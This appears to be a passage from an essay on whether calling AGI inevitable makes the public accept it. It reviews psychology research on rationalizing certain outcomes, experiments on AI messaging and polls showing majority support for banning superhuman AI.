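How much we learn from hearing a claim depends partly on the speaker's interest in making it. Suppose a company would call AGI inevitable 95% of the time if it were inevitable, and 70% of the time if it weren't, because the claim attracts staff and money either way. Someone who was 40% sure that AGI is inevitable should become about 47% sure on hearing the claim. If the company would say it equally often in both cases, they should stay at 40%. They should go below 40% only if the company is less likely to make the claim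 when it is true than when it is false.

The critics have interests too. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds AI that he hopes will keep people in work, so it benefits if engineers and investors believe that technology can be steered. Readers can check his examples of wheels and solar panels for themselves, so his interest is no reason to reject them. The same is true of Barnett and colleagues' examples.

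### How people respond to what seems certain

In 2002 Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost published two experiments on how people's opinions change when an outcome starts to look certain. In one, before the American presidential election of 2000, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people who supported neither party. They gave different groups different estimates of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans found a win for the opposing candidate more desirable when it seemed more likely, and a win for their own candidate less desirable when it seemed less likely. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

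In the second experiment, Kay, Jimenez and Jost asked 203 students about changes in tuition fees. Again, those who expected an unwelcome change came to see it as less bad, but only when the change was large enough to matter to them. The researchers concluded that people begin to rationalize an outcome before it happens if they care about it and can't control it.

This seems to conflict with the well-known finding that people who feel their freedom is under threat want it more. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons tried to reconcile the two in 2012. In one of their two experiments, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. Others read that it would probably take effect, but that there was still a small chance officials would vote it down.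 Compared with participants who read nothing about a government decision, those told the change was certain viewed the lower limits more favourably, while those told it could still be voted down viewed them less favourably.

In 2018 Laurin reported three field studies, one of them preregistered, of changes that people already knew were coming. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before. Before Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, smokers estimated that they had done about 15% of their smoking there. After the ban, they remembered the share as about 8%, which made the loss seem smaller. Americans also viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the days after his inauguration than in the days before it.

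These findings fit together, but they are not yet very secure. The 2012 experiments were fairly small, and the field studies tested something slightly different, which was how people respond when a future that was already certain becomes the present. In 2018 a large group of laboratories repeated another experiment by some of the same researchers, Kay, Laurin, Fitzsimons and a colleague, on whether reminders of order in the world make people keener to pursue their goals. The laboratories tested several thousand participants and found practically no effect. That experiment tested a different hypothesis, so the failed replication doesn't refute the results on restrictions, but those would also be worth replicating with larger samples.

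Certainty about an outcome might also discourage people from acting, even if it doesn't change what they want. In 2020 Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published experiments on election forecasts. People who read a candidate's probability of winning were more confident about the result than people who read the expected share of the vote. In a game where voting cost money, players voted less often when the stated probabilities heavily favored one side. This effect is closer to the resignation that Siebold and colleagues describe, though not voting in a game is much less serious than despairing of the future.

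How far these findings apply to superintelligence is uncertain. A government can enforce a speed limit from a date everyone knows, but a chief executive who says that AGI is coming can't guarantee it, and the audience will hear other people say that it can be stopped. Most listeners will therefore probably think there is still some chance of avoiding it. If the 2012 result carries over, claiming that AGI is inevitable would increase opposition to it, except among people who believed the claim completely, who would accept it. But the result may not carry over, because superintelligence isn't a restriction on one familiar freedom, and many people hope to benefit from it.

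### Experiments on messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have given randomly assigned groups descriptions of AI that differ only in whether they call the technology inevitable. Researchers have tested other kinds of messages. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) examines how wording and pictures affect opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on news coverage.

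Wording can change what people want governments to do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. But claims that AI is inevitable might work quite differently because, unlike the positive messages, they don't give people a reason to like AI.

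The FrameWorks Institute, which advises organizations on how to talk about social problems, has tested descriptions of AI that are closer to the opposite of an inevitability claim. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends naming the people who choose an AI system's goals, select its data, design it and decide how to use its results, which it says "restores agency and responsibility to humans". Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that before reading anything, some participants described AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions of AI made participants less inclined to think of it that way. This result doesn't show that participants also became more confident that society can refuse a technology.

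The missing experiment would be easy to design. One group would read that superintelligence will arrive whatever governments do, a second that it will probably arrive but governments could still stop it, and a third would read the same facts with no statement about whether anyone could stop it. Researchers would ask people in each group whether they supported a ban and thought it could work, and perhaps invite them to sign a petition. If Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's result applies here, opposition to superintelligence should be lowest in the first group and highest in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or nearly 4,700 in all. That is more than twice as many as Brodeur and colleagues recruited, but the companies and foundations that argue about AI could easily afford it.

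Until someone does this, we can say that inevitability claims are common and useful to the people who make them, and that people sometimes adapt to outcomes they think are certain, but not that calling AI inevitable makes the public accept it.

### What the public wants

In polls, many people say they don't want superintelligence, at least on present terms. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI more intelligent than humans. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

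The 64% combines two groups. People who want proof of safety first might welcome superintelligence later, while people who answered "never" would refuse it even if it were safe. Both polls came from organizations that wanted this sort of result. But in an academic survey from 2023, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI more intelligent than humans, so the sponsors' influence probably doesn't explain most of the opposition. However, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports that survey, acknowledges that the researchers did not systematically vary how they framed the questions.

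Opinions may also be less settled than these majorities suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest such share for any policy in the survey. The researchers suggest that AI is too new for the parties to have established positions on it. People whose party has no clear position may be easier to persuade in either direction.

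These polls measure what people want, but hardly anyone seems to have asked whether people think superintelligence can be avoided. The nearest evidence is a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which about six in ten Americans said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Someone can want more control over a chatbot at work and still believe that a treaty could stop superintelligence.

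The difference matters for politics. If half of the 64% thought that superintelligence was coming anyway, only about a third of American adults would both want limits and expect them to work. Campaigners would then need to convince people that a ban was possible, and further warnings about the danger might do little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) instead recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health to create demand for regulation. That might bring in people who consider extinction remote, but it wouldn't help with those who are already worried and think nothing can be done.

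Pollsters would learn more by asking people how likely superintelligence is within twenty years if governments do nothing, and how likely it is if the United States and China ban it together. The gap between the two answers would show how much power people think governments have to prevent it. Pollsters would have to repeat the questions, because Laurin's field studies suggest that people can change their minds within days once something they opposed has happened.
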